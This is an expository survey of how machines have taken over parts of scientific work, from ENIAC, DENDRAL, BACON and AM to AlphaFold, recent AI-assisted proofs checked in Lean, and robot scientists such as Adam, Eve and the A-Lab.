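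*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It found that AlphaFold's scores correlated with how strongly other proteins bind to a protein called LC8. It concludes that AlphaFold probably did learn an energy function, but one that resembles the real one only near stable shapes. This fits most of the evidence. AlphaFold can distinguish good structures from poor ones when the protein is of a familiar kind, but it is unreliable when someone changes the chemistry or asks which of two stable shapes is favored, and a theory of folding ought to handle both cases.

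Even if AlphaFold contained a complete energy function, biologists would still have to extract it from millions of parameters and express it in a form they could use elsewhere, which nobody has done. So AlphaFold has given biologists many structures, but so far little new understanding of why proteins fold.

### Which step did AlphaFold automate?

A biologist who wants the structure of one protein can use AlphaFold instead of growing the crystal, collecting the X-ray data and fitting the chain. In the terms of the enzyme experiment, those steps are execution and pattern-finding. Biologists had been asking the question for decades, so DeepMind did not have to choose it. Biologists had also decided that the answer should be a set of atomic coordinates, collected the examples and agreed on a score. Like a genetic search, the program still depended on the concepts that defined the task, although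 it needed no hypothesis about the individual case.

The case still doesn't fit a simple rule that experiments come first. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* puts AlphaFold's database at more than 200 million predicted structures, and most of those proteins have no experimental structure. AlphaFold also did work that many people had expected theory to do. Scientists had long tried to calculate structures from physical forces, but even moderately large proteins proved too difficult. AlphaFold learned from examples instead. If something similar could happen in alignment research, some problems might not need the concepts that people are now looking for, although the field has no comparable archive of examples or agreed way to score results.

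Comparing proteins with RNA makes it easier to judge how much protein prediction depended on the archive. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, but the PDB has far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2024 CASP contest, which included 42 RNA targets. Deep learning did no better on these than traditional methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was available. For single proteins, by contrast, most predictions were probably as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allowed.

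Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of RNA structures is the most likely reason, but RNA may also be harder to predict. Evolutionary data also seems important. Programs still struggle to predict how an antibody binds to its target, probably because the two did not evolve together, so the alignment contains little information about where they touch.

### What happened to the experiments

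*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of work before AlphaFold had produced experimental structures covering 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold 2 made confident predictions for 58%.

The archive's growth does not appear to have slowed since AlphaFold. *Conformational ensembles for protein structure prediction* reports that it held more than 225,000 structures by 2025. It had gained an average of about 12,000 a year since April 2018, compared with about 11,000 in 2017, before AlphaFold. Nobody knows how many it would have gained without AlphaFold, and experiments were becoming easier over the same period because of improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules without needing a crystal.

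A 2025 Innovation Growth Lab analysis, which DeepMind has publicised, found that individual researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that these tended to be less like known structures. That would suggest that prediction and experiment support each other, but laboratories that adopt a new tool early may have been about to produce more anyway. The same problem affected the comparison of scientists' careers published in Nature.

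Predictions could plausibly lead to more experiments because a crystallographer who has no similar structure from which to borrow the missing offsets can now start from a prediction. IUCr reproduces a likely future workflow for crystallography that begins with an AlphaFold prediction of each chain. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, say that predictions are becoming the "requisite starting point" for many protein scientists. Experimenters can also use predictions to check their own work. In the 2024 contest, comparing predictions with the raw data led an assessor to suggest improvements to three experimental structures.

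A predicted structure may be enough for some uses. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) describes earlier searches for molecules that bind to a protein, in which AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many useful molecules as experimental structures did, and of similar quality. With a predicted structure, researchers didn't have to determine the structure by experiment, but they still had to test the molecules in a laboratory.

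It is less clear whether AlphaFold has changed what structural biologists study. BioXFEL's *Structural biology is solved* (2022) urged them to turn from static structures to how proteins move and work. It calls for an extensive database of the paths atoms follow as proteins function, so experimenters would again have to collect the data before a program could learn from it.

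## Calculation, proof and the search for laws

AlphaFold learned from examples to predict protein structures, which theorists had hoped to calculate from physical forces. Machines took over calculations much earlier where theorists already knew the method and only lacked the time. Machines began doing formal work at about the same time as routine chemistry, which is the main evidence against the claim that theory-building is automated late.

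*A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reverses the order, describing sixty years in which scientists delegated "first inference, then search, then measurement, then the full workflow". This is also too simple, because it starts in 1965 and so leaves out the automatic titrators of the 1930s and the AutoAnalyzer.

### Calculation

Before the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person who did arithmetic for a living. With a desk calculator, a human computer took about 20 hours to calculate the path of one artillery shell. ENIAC, an electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, took about 30 seconds. Its first large job, which began in December 1945, was to help theorists at Los Alamos find out whether a proposed hydrogen bomb would work. Hospitals got the AutoAnalyzer more than a decade later.

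The physicists chose the equations, simplified them and supplied the starting conditions, and ENIAC calculated the results. In the enzyme experiment, this calculation corresponds to deriving a prediction from the equation for the reaction rate.

Sometimes the results led people to form a new concept. In the early 1950s, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used a computer at Los Alamos to simulate a row of weights joined by springs that did not quite obey the usual linear law. They expected the energy to spread gradually from one simple vibration to all the others. Instead, most of it kept returning to the first. About ten years later, Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal explained this using solitons, their name for waves that keep their shape after passing through one another. The computer had produced the numbers, but people had to recognise that they were odd and explain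 them.

Theorists also spend a lot of time rearranging symbols. In 1963 the physicist Martinus Veltman wrote Schoonschip, a program that did the algebra for predictions in particle physics. A common step in this algebra is expanding a product of matrices into a sum. Four matrices give 3 terms, eight give 105 and twelve give 10,395, so a person is almost certain to make mistakes in the longer sums.

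The 19th-century French astronomer Charles Delaunay spent about 20 years deriving a formula for the Moon's position. In 1970 André Deprit, Jacques Henrard and Arnold Rom repeated the derivation on a computer in about 20 hours and found that Delaunay had made very few errors.

### Proof

The Logic Theorist ran in 1956, about the time the AutoAnalyzer went on sale. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and asked it to prove theorems from the book.

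The Logic Theorist worked mainly backwards. To prove a statement B, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem of the form "A implies B", then tried to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it could look for "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C". It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was shorter than the book's. A few years later, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a more systematic method and proved more than 200 theorems from the same book in under an hour.

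All these theorems were already known. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to help prove one that was not, the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border never match. Their argument went like this:

1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the one with the fewest regions.
2. Find a set of small arrangements of regions such that every map of this kind must contain at least one of them.
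3. Show that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that if a map containing it needed five colours, a smaller map would too.
4. The smallest map that needs five colours would then imply a smaller one, which is impossible, so no such map exists.

Appel and Haken's set contained well over a thousand arrangements, and the computer spent more than a thousand hours checking that they were reducible. Mathematicians had developed the idea of reducibility decades earlier, and the program applied it to each arrangement. Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner used a second program to verify every step of a later version of the proof.

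For a long time, machines mostly proved easy theorems, or hard ones that people had already reduced to a large number of cases. An exception came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of logic that had been open since the 1930s. Formal work therefore ranges widely in difficulty. Machines did arithmetic before robots entered drug laboratories, but they seldom found original proofs of open problems until much later.

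### DENDRAL

DENDRAL applied formal reasoning to laboratory data. A group at Stanford began work on it in 1965, after the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had wondered who would interpret the readings if NASA sent a mass spectrometer to Mars. In such an instrument molecules break up, and a detector records the masses of the charged pieces. DENDRAL had to work out the original structure from those masses, in three stages:

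1. Plan. The program applied chemists' rules to the spectrum to narrow the possibilities, for example to ketones, which have an oxygen atom double-bonded to a carbon that sits between two other carbons.
2. Generate. It listed every structure that had the right formula and met these constraints, without repeating any.
3. Test. It predicted how each candidate would break up and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the spectrum.

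Suppose the formula is C₅H₁₀O and the molecule is a ketone. There are three candidates. Ketones tend to break next to the carbon that holds the oxygen, which gives these masses:

| Candidate | Main pieces containing the oxygen |
|---|---|
| 3-pentanone | 57 |
| 2-pentanone | 43, 71 |
| 3-methyl-2-butanone | 43, 71 |

A strong peak at 57 points to 3-pentanone. Peaks at 43 and 71 fit both of the other candidates, so the program needs another rule to separate them. In 2-pentanone, a hydrogen atom can move across the molecule as it breaks, producing a piece of mass 58. The last candidate has no hydrogen in the right place for this to happen.

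The program therefore depended on how much chemistry people had put into it. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* credits the chemist Carl Djerassi with the rules that made its inferences believable, and Bruce Buchanan with building the system. King describes how a later program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from example spectra. It still used a vocabulary of atoms and bonds that chemists had chosen.

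DENDRAL does not fit the simple pattern well. It automated part of the skilled work of interpreting results about twenty years before drug companies adopted high-throughput screening. This was possible because every candidate answer could be listed, much as a finite genome makes it possible to test every common variant. Chemists knew how atoms can combine, so a program could enumerate the structures, and they knew enough about how molecules break apart to test each one.

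### BACON and Kepler's third law

DENDRAL used known laws of chemistry. BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow developed in the late 1970s and 1980s, looked for the laws themselves. In its simplest form it took a table of numbers and applied three rules:

- If a quantity has nearly the same value in every row, report that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
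- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.

Here are the six planets known to Kepler. D is the average distance from the Sun, as a multiple of the Earth's, and P is the time to complete an orbit, in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
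| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

The planets' distances from the sun (D) and orbital periods (P) rise together, so BACON calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant. This is Kepler's third law.

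None of the rules is about planets. The same approach also recovered other laws, including the ideal gas law. For King, BACON mattered because it showed that people could break down part of scientific discovery into explicit operations, not because it rediscovered old laws.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in a 1992 paper, "High-level perception, representation, and analogy", that the hard part was over before BACON started. BACON received a short, clean table of the planets' distances and periods and an instruction to find a formula connecting them. Kepler spent years on the motions of the planets, but they thought he might have needed only a few hours if he had begun with the same table and instruction.

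Column D shows how much earlier work went into the table. Astronomers observe only directions from a moving Earth, and they need a model of where everything is to turn these into distances from the Sun. In a model with the Earth at the centre, a planet's average distance from the Sun isn't a natural quantity to calculate. Somebody also had to leave out each planet's brightness, colour and astrological significance. With two columns BACON has one pair to compare, but with 20 it would have 190 before it created any new quantities, and coincidences would become more likely.

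Simon, Langley and their colleagues did not claim that BACON covered all of discovery. Their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery* treats finding problems, designing instruments and choosing representations as further parts of science, and suggests that these could be forms of search too. The researchers could also reply that scientists rarely start from nothing. By Kepler's time, Copernicus had already put the Sun at the centre and estimated the planets' distances from it. Simon noted that Kepler had first favoured something close to a square law, which corresponds to the D²/P that BACON generates and then rejects.

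Yulin Qin and Simon (1990) gave students the distances and periods without saying what the numbers meant, and four of 14 found the law. This supports Simon's view that ordinary problem-solving can produce it. But it also supports the critics, since students who had been given the right columns could find in an hour or so a law that took Kepler years.

A later version, BACON.4, did create quantities not in its data. Suppose one battery drives currents of 3, 4 and 6 through three different wires, and another drives 6, 8 and 12 through the same wires. The program could assign the numbers 3, 4 and 6 to the wires, then find that current divided by this number is 1 for the first battery and 2 for the second. The number measures each wire's conductance, which nobody had entered. BACON.4 similarly arrived at specific heat, a concept Joseph Black had helped to introduce.

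This should count as a small piece of concept formation, because the new quantity makes a simple law possible. But most of what BACON did was still pattern-finding, and Langley and his colleagues had given the program the general idea that an object may have a hidden constant property. They also chose experiments in which the objects had one.

### AM's mathematical concepts

Douglas Lenat designed his 1976 program AM to invent concepts. It began with about 115 elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for creating new ones and judging how interesting they were. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising one that had too few examples, and worked on whichever task had the highest score rather than trying to prove a given theorem.

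AM arrived at the natural numbers, then at addition and multiplication, and it obtained the divisors of a number by reversing multiplication. One of its rules was to look at extreme cases, so it examined numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. Numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with three are the squares of primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew both statements, but Lenat had not entered them.

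Critics questioned how much of this work AM had done itself. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's published descriptions did not match the program closely enough for readers to tell. Some important steps seemed to depend on special-purpose code. Lenat also watched the runs, named the concepts he recognised and could direct AM's attention to them. Someone who already knows what a prime is can easily see that AM has found a good concept, but might mistake an equally good one in an unfamiliar field for noise.

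Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation that year in "Why AM and EURISKO appear to work", attributing part of AM's success to Lenat's choice of programming language. AM created concepts by making small changes to short programs in Lisp, a language with close links to mathematical logic. In elementary mathematics, these changes often produced other meaningful ideas. As AM moved further from its starting concepts, fewer changes produced meaningful ideas, and its rules for judging which concepts were interesting didn't improve to keep up.

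AM's record is therefore ambiguous, unlike the Logic Theorist's. Anyone can check a proof of a theorem in *Principia*, but there is no similar test for whether a program invented a concept or its author found one in the output.

### Proofs of open problems

Language models made far harder mathematics possible for machines, after a false start. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on the website Weil had used meant only that its owner, Thomas Bloom, knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed.

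A general-purpose model at OpenAI produced a real result in May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best, in which case the maximum would grow only slightly faster than n. The model found an infinite family of better arrangements, with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

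In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which includes solutions to two more Erdős problems and proofs that a computer can check. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. The proofs may still be correct, but the complaint makes those two results weaker evidence of original thought. Epoch AI has since built a test from 68 Erdős problems with no known solution as of August 2026, so models trained before then cannot succeed by recalling an answer.

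Scores on problems with known answers rose just as fast. In July 2025, when Epoch launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the correction can't account for most of the rise.

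On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to a much more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a shrinking vortex speeds up without limit in a finite time, although the total energy stays finite.

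The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and took 88 hours. People still made some important choices. They gave the versions of the problem that required proving smoothness and the versions that required disproving it to separate groups. When other agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's researchers moved resources to Navier–Stokes and gave the solution to the agents working on that problem. The researchers also used a program to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

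Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denies seeing their work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

Machines have also contributed to theoretical physics. A February 2026 preprint by Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca and colleagues, "Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero", concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had generally assumed that a certain kind of gluon interaction could not happen at the simplest level of approximation. The human researchers identified special conditions in which it could, and worked out complicated formulas for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified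 these and guessed a formula for any number. Another OpenAI model then found a proof in about 12 hours, which the researchers checked. As with BACON, people chose the quantities and the special case, and the machine found the pattern, but this problem was far more difficult and the models also proved that the pattern always holds.

### What people have checked

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described attempts at ten research problems and noted that they were hard to verify without expert review. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, reduces this difficulty because its proofs are detailed enough for a small program to check every step.

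OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, included both checked and unchecked proofs. It contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

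A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign in one had invalidated its argument and a construction used in the other two. It revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error rate can't be estimated from these 17 of the 722 manuscripts, since nobody could have read the rest carefully in that time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

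Relevance and quality were also concerns. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. The manuscripts evidently vary a great deal. Mathematicians now have to decide which results to spend their limited time on, much as a drug company does when it has a thousand unconfirmed hits.

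In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected spacing. The proof runs to 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

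1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported doing this without errors.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the one in Mathlib, in case the proof was of something subtly different.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted it.

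A machine check still requires people because of the first and third grounds. Lean can verify that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but somebody has to validate the statement by judging whether it expresses the question mathematicians meant to ask. Validation was relatively easy here because experts had agreed on the wording before anyone had a proof.

Navier–Stokes is less straightforward because the versions of the official problem that OpenAI's agents settled allow an outside force. Many mathematicians would still like to know whether a fluid can break down without one. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that this proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released.

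By late November 2026, then, confidence in the main results rested on very different evidence:

| Result | Date in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproof) | May | Outside mathematicians checked the proof |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | September | OpenAI published a Lean proof, which it had checked itself |
| 722 manuscripts | October | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results; three withdrawals in a day |
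| Riemann Hypothesis | November | Outside specialists certified the Lean statement and proof |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | November | A paper that, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports, no outsider had yet checked |

The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is not a sign of doubt about the proof.

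### New proofs and new concepts

The Riemann proof is also the best recent candidate for a new concept from an AI. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao explained why people valued the problem so highly. He thought solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. If he was right, the proof should contain one or the other.

Nobody yet knows whether it does. The Lean communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof", but they certified only that it is correct. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. A connection between known areas would be a different achievement from a new concept, although it might be just as valuable.

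The credit is also hard to divide. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied several key steps. He admits that he has not mastered those parts and warns that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Alpöge may not understand Claude's output well enough to recognise any new concept it contains, whereas the risk with AM was that Lenat read too much into its output.

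AI may also have begun to choose questions, which is another part of concept formation. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's October release were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that nobody at the company was likely to have thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, Buzzard's seven relevant papers out of 30 suggest that posing a question is easier than posing one that specialists care about.

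Formal work was not automated late, but there are far fewer clear cases of automated concept formation, and people still argue about the best-known ones. This may be partly because success in forming concepts takes longer to recognise. Specialists could certify a 17-million-line proof in a day because they had already agreed on the statement it had to prove. Mathematicians have no such statement against which to check a new concept, and usually learn how useful it is by working with it for years.

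## Robot scientists and self-driving laboratories

A biologist can often test a hypothesis about yeast within a week, while mathematicians may need years to judge a new concept. Quick tests make it practical to build a closed loop, in which a machine uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one without human intervention. Such a machine also decides which data to collect, whereas the robots in an ordinary drug screen test the whole library regardless of the results, and BACON searched tables that people had already compiled.

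Letting a machine use its results to choose the next experiment can save a lot of work, since most experiments a laboratory could run would add little to existing knowledge. It also makes misreadings more serious. If the machine misinterprets one result, it may choose the wrong experiment next, or stop because it appears to have succeeded.

### An early loop in electrochemistry

King credits Jan Żytkow, one of BACON's developers, and his colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly. *Automated Discovery in a Chemistry Laboratory* (Żytkow, Zhu and Hussam, 1990) describes how they connected FAHRENHEIT, a program descended from BACON, to an instrument that detects small amounts of metal in a solution.

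The instrument applies pulses of voltage and measures the change in current. Each metal produces a peak at its own voltage, and the height of the peak depends on the amount of that metal. Stronger pulses make the measurement more sensitive, up to a point, but they also make the metals harder to tell apart. A chemist therefore wants equations that relate the peaks to the strength of the pulse.

FAHRENHEIT began by repeating one measurement of copper, lead and cadmium 20 times to find out how long the electrode, a hanging drop of mercury, stayed reliable. Based on the results, the researchers decided to replace the drop after seven measurements. The program then tried seven pulse strengths, located the three peaks each time and found six regularities in how they changed. Where the researchers could compare its results with a chemist's, the two agreed within experimental error. The second run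 took 50 minutes, and Żytkow and colleagues estimated that the same work would take a person several days.

People prepared the samples and replaced the mercury. They also had to connect the two studies. FAHRENHEIT could find when the readings began to drift, but it couldn't conclude that someone should change the drop before then.

Many laboratories already had software that varied an instrument's settings in a fixed pattern. FAHRENHEIT could concentrate its measurements at the settings where they would most improve the equations, but it did not choose between explanations.

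### Choosing experiments by cost and information

King's group built what they called a robot scientist, a machine that chose between explanations. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes the machine's first task, matching yeast genes to the steps by which yeast makes certain amino acids.

Suppose yeast turns substance A into B, B into C, and C into D, which it needs to grow. Each step needs an enzyme, and each enzyme is encoded by a gene. If biologists delete the gene for the enzyme that turns B into C, the yeast stops growing. Adding C to its food restores growth, but adding B does not. By testing which substances restore growth, a biologist can work out which step a deleted gene was responsible for.

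The program had a logical model of the pathway and chose tests by weighing their cost against how much they would narrow down the possibilities. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and later tests will cost £10 each on average. A good yes-or-no test halves the number of hypotheses, so n hypotheses need about log₂(n) further tests, and

expected total cost = cost of this test + £10 × expected log₂(hypotheses left)

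- Test A costs £4 and splits the hypotheses four and four. The expected total is £4 + £10 × 2 = £24.
- Test B costs £1 and separates one hypothesis from the other seven. The expected total is £1 + £10 × (7/8) × log₂(7), or about £25.60.

Test A is the better choice even though it costs four times as much. If it cost £8, the expected total would rise to £28 and test B would be better.

In the yeast experiments, this kind of strategy cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest test, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It was also competitive with people's choices. But the machine was only partly automated, and it was reconstructing a pathway that biologists already understood.

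Its successor, Adam, did all the routine handling. It had a freezer of yeast strains, three incubators, three robot arms, and instruments that measured yeast growth by how cloudy each well became. It could start more than a thousand experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. A technician only had to bring supplies and remove waste, although Adam's builders advised keeping one nearby because the system was "brittle". Adam repeated the 2004 experiments with slightly better results.

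### Adam's 20 hypotheses

Adam's next task was to find something biologists didn't know. They had good reason to think certain reactions took place in yeast, but had not identified the genes for the enzymes involved, which are called "orphan" enzymes.

Adam's builders gave it a model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 substances. Such a model differs from an encyclopedia, according to Scientific American, because software can use it to make predictions. The University of Cambridge reports that two of its biologists helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions.

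According to the *Supporting Online Material* that Adam's builders published in 2009, it then worked like this:

1. Adam listed the reactions with no known gene and kept those whose loss should affect growth.
2. It looked up genes that encode the same kind of enzyme in other organisms.
3. It searched yeast for similar genes. Each good match became a hypothesis that this gene encodes that enzyme.
4. For each hypothesis, it looked for nutrients within two reactions of the enzyme and checked which ones it had available.
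5. Its robots grew normal yeast and a strain without the gene, each with and without the nutrient.
6. Its software compared the growth curves.

Roughly speaking, the comparison was

(growth of deleted strain with nutrient − without) − (growth of normal yeast with nutrient − without)

If the gene has nothing to do with the reaction, this should be close to zero. Biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect, so Adam was looking for small differences. It grew 24 copies of each of the four combinations on a 96-well plate, arranged so that conditions in one part of the plate would not favour any one combination.

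Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so 13 orphan enzymes allow about 78,000 pairs of gene and enzyme. Adam narrowed these down to 20 hypotheses. But every hypothesis it could consider had the same form, which people had chosen.

King describes Adam as revising the probabilities of its hypotheses. For the orphan enzymes, however, its builders reported a p-value for each hypothesis, which isn't the probability that the hypothesis is true. Adam also chose its tests for these enzymes by looking for available nutrients near the missing enzyme, not by the calculation of cost and information it used for the amino acids. So Adam used the most sophisticated part of its loop on a problem people had already solved, and made its new findings with a more routine procedure.

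The results for the 20 hypotheses were:

| Result | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Below the threshold of p = 0.05, with no earlier evidence | 12 |
| Below the threshold, but biologists already had good evidence | 5 |
| Below the threshold, but probably wrong | 1 |
| Above the threshold | 2 |

When Adam's builders searched the literature by hand, they found that biologists had already established the links proposed in six of the hypotheses, including one of the two above the threshold. Adam had missed this evidence because its database was incomplete. The overlap was useful as a check, since it showed that Adam had reached the right answer in cases where the answer was already known.

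The 12 new results depend mostly on yeast growth, which is indirect evidence of what a gene does. For a more direct test, the researchers took three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme involved in making lysine, purified the proteins they encode, and mixed them with the chemicals the enzyme acts on. All three proteins carried out the reaction. One of the three links was already in the literature, so this test covered only two of the 12 new results. The researchers also made yeast strains that lacked two of the three genes, and their growth was consistent with Adam's conclusions.

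Adam's builders described the knowledge it produced as modest but not trivial, because biochemists had studied the lysine enzyme since the 1950s without settling which genes encoded it. One likely reason is that 14 of the 20 genes have close relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome. If a relative can do part of a deleted gene's work, the deletion has little visible effect. Detecting that effect takes many careful repeats, which robots are good at.

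The probable mistake involved a gene called BCY1, which Adam linked to an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 nutrients Adam tested affected growth as predicted, and the p-value was below 1 in 10,000. But other evidence shows that BCY1 helps regulate various enzymes, which might explain the differences in growth. Adam's model included reactions but not regulation, so more growth experiments of the same kind would have made the p-value smaller without adding that explanation to the hypotheses Adam could consider.

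### Eve

King's second robot scientist, Eve, looked for drugs. In an essay for the OECD, King, Peter and Courtney describe three stages in its work. Eve first screened part of a compound library in the ordinary way, then retested the promising compounds. Finally, it fitted a statistical model that predicted a compound's activity from its structure, used the model to choose more compounds, tested them and fitted the model again.

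For example, if most of the active compounds so far share a particular ring of atoms, Eve can test others with that ring before compounds that look nothing like them. This uses fewer compounds than testing everything, but it may miss a good compound because nothing like it has worked before. Eve's builders modelled the economics and found that its approach would beat a standard screen under most circumstances, mainly by saving time and compounds.

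King and colleagues consider its most significant finding to be about triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient of some toothpastes. Triclosan blocks the malaria parasite's version of dihydrofolate reductase, the enzyme that trimethoprim blocks in bacteria. Scientists already knew that triclosan could kill the parasite, so part of the new information was the mechanism.

Eve's models predict which compounds will be active but don't explain why. They are hypotheses in a sense, because the next experiment can show they are wrong, but Eve did not compare explanations as Adam did. King therefore treats Adam as the ancestor of "AI scientists" and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories, which search for the best result within limits set by people.

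### The A-Lab

The best-known self-driving laboratory is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The corrected paper gives 36 of 57, or 63%.

Researchers chose the A-Lab's targets from databases of compounds that calculations predict to be stable or nearly so. For each target, one program proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published recipes for similar compounds, and another suggested a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Software then estimated how much of the product was the target. If it was less than half, the lab tried another recipe.

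The A-Lab chose the new recipe using a record of which pairs of substances had reacted in earlier attempts. One target was a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The original ingredients formed two intermediate substances that had very little energy left to release by reacting further, so the process stalled. The A-Lab found ingredients that formed a different intermediate with nearly ten times as much energy left to release, and the yield rose by about 70%.

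Thirty of the A-Lab's 36 successes did not depend on the loop, because they came from recipes modelled on the literature, before the lab had learned anything from its own results. Learning improved the yield for nine targets, six of which the earlier recipes had failed to produce at all.

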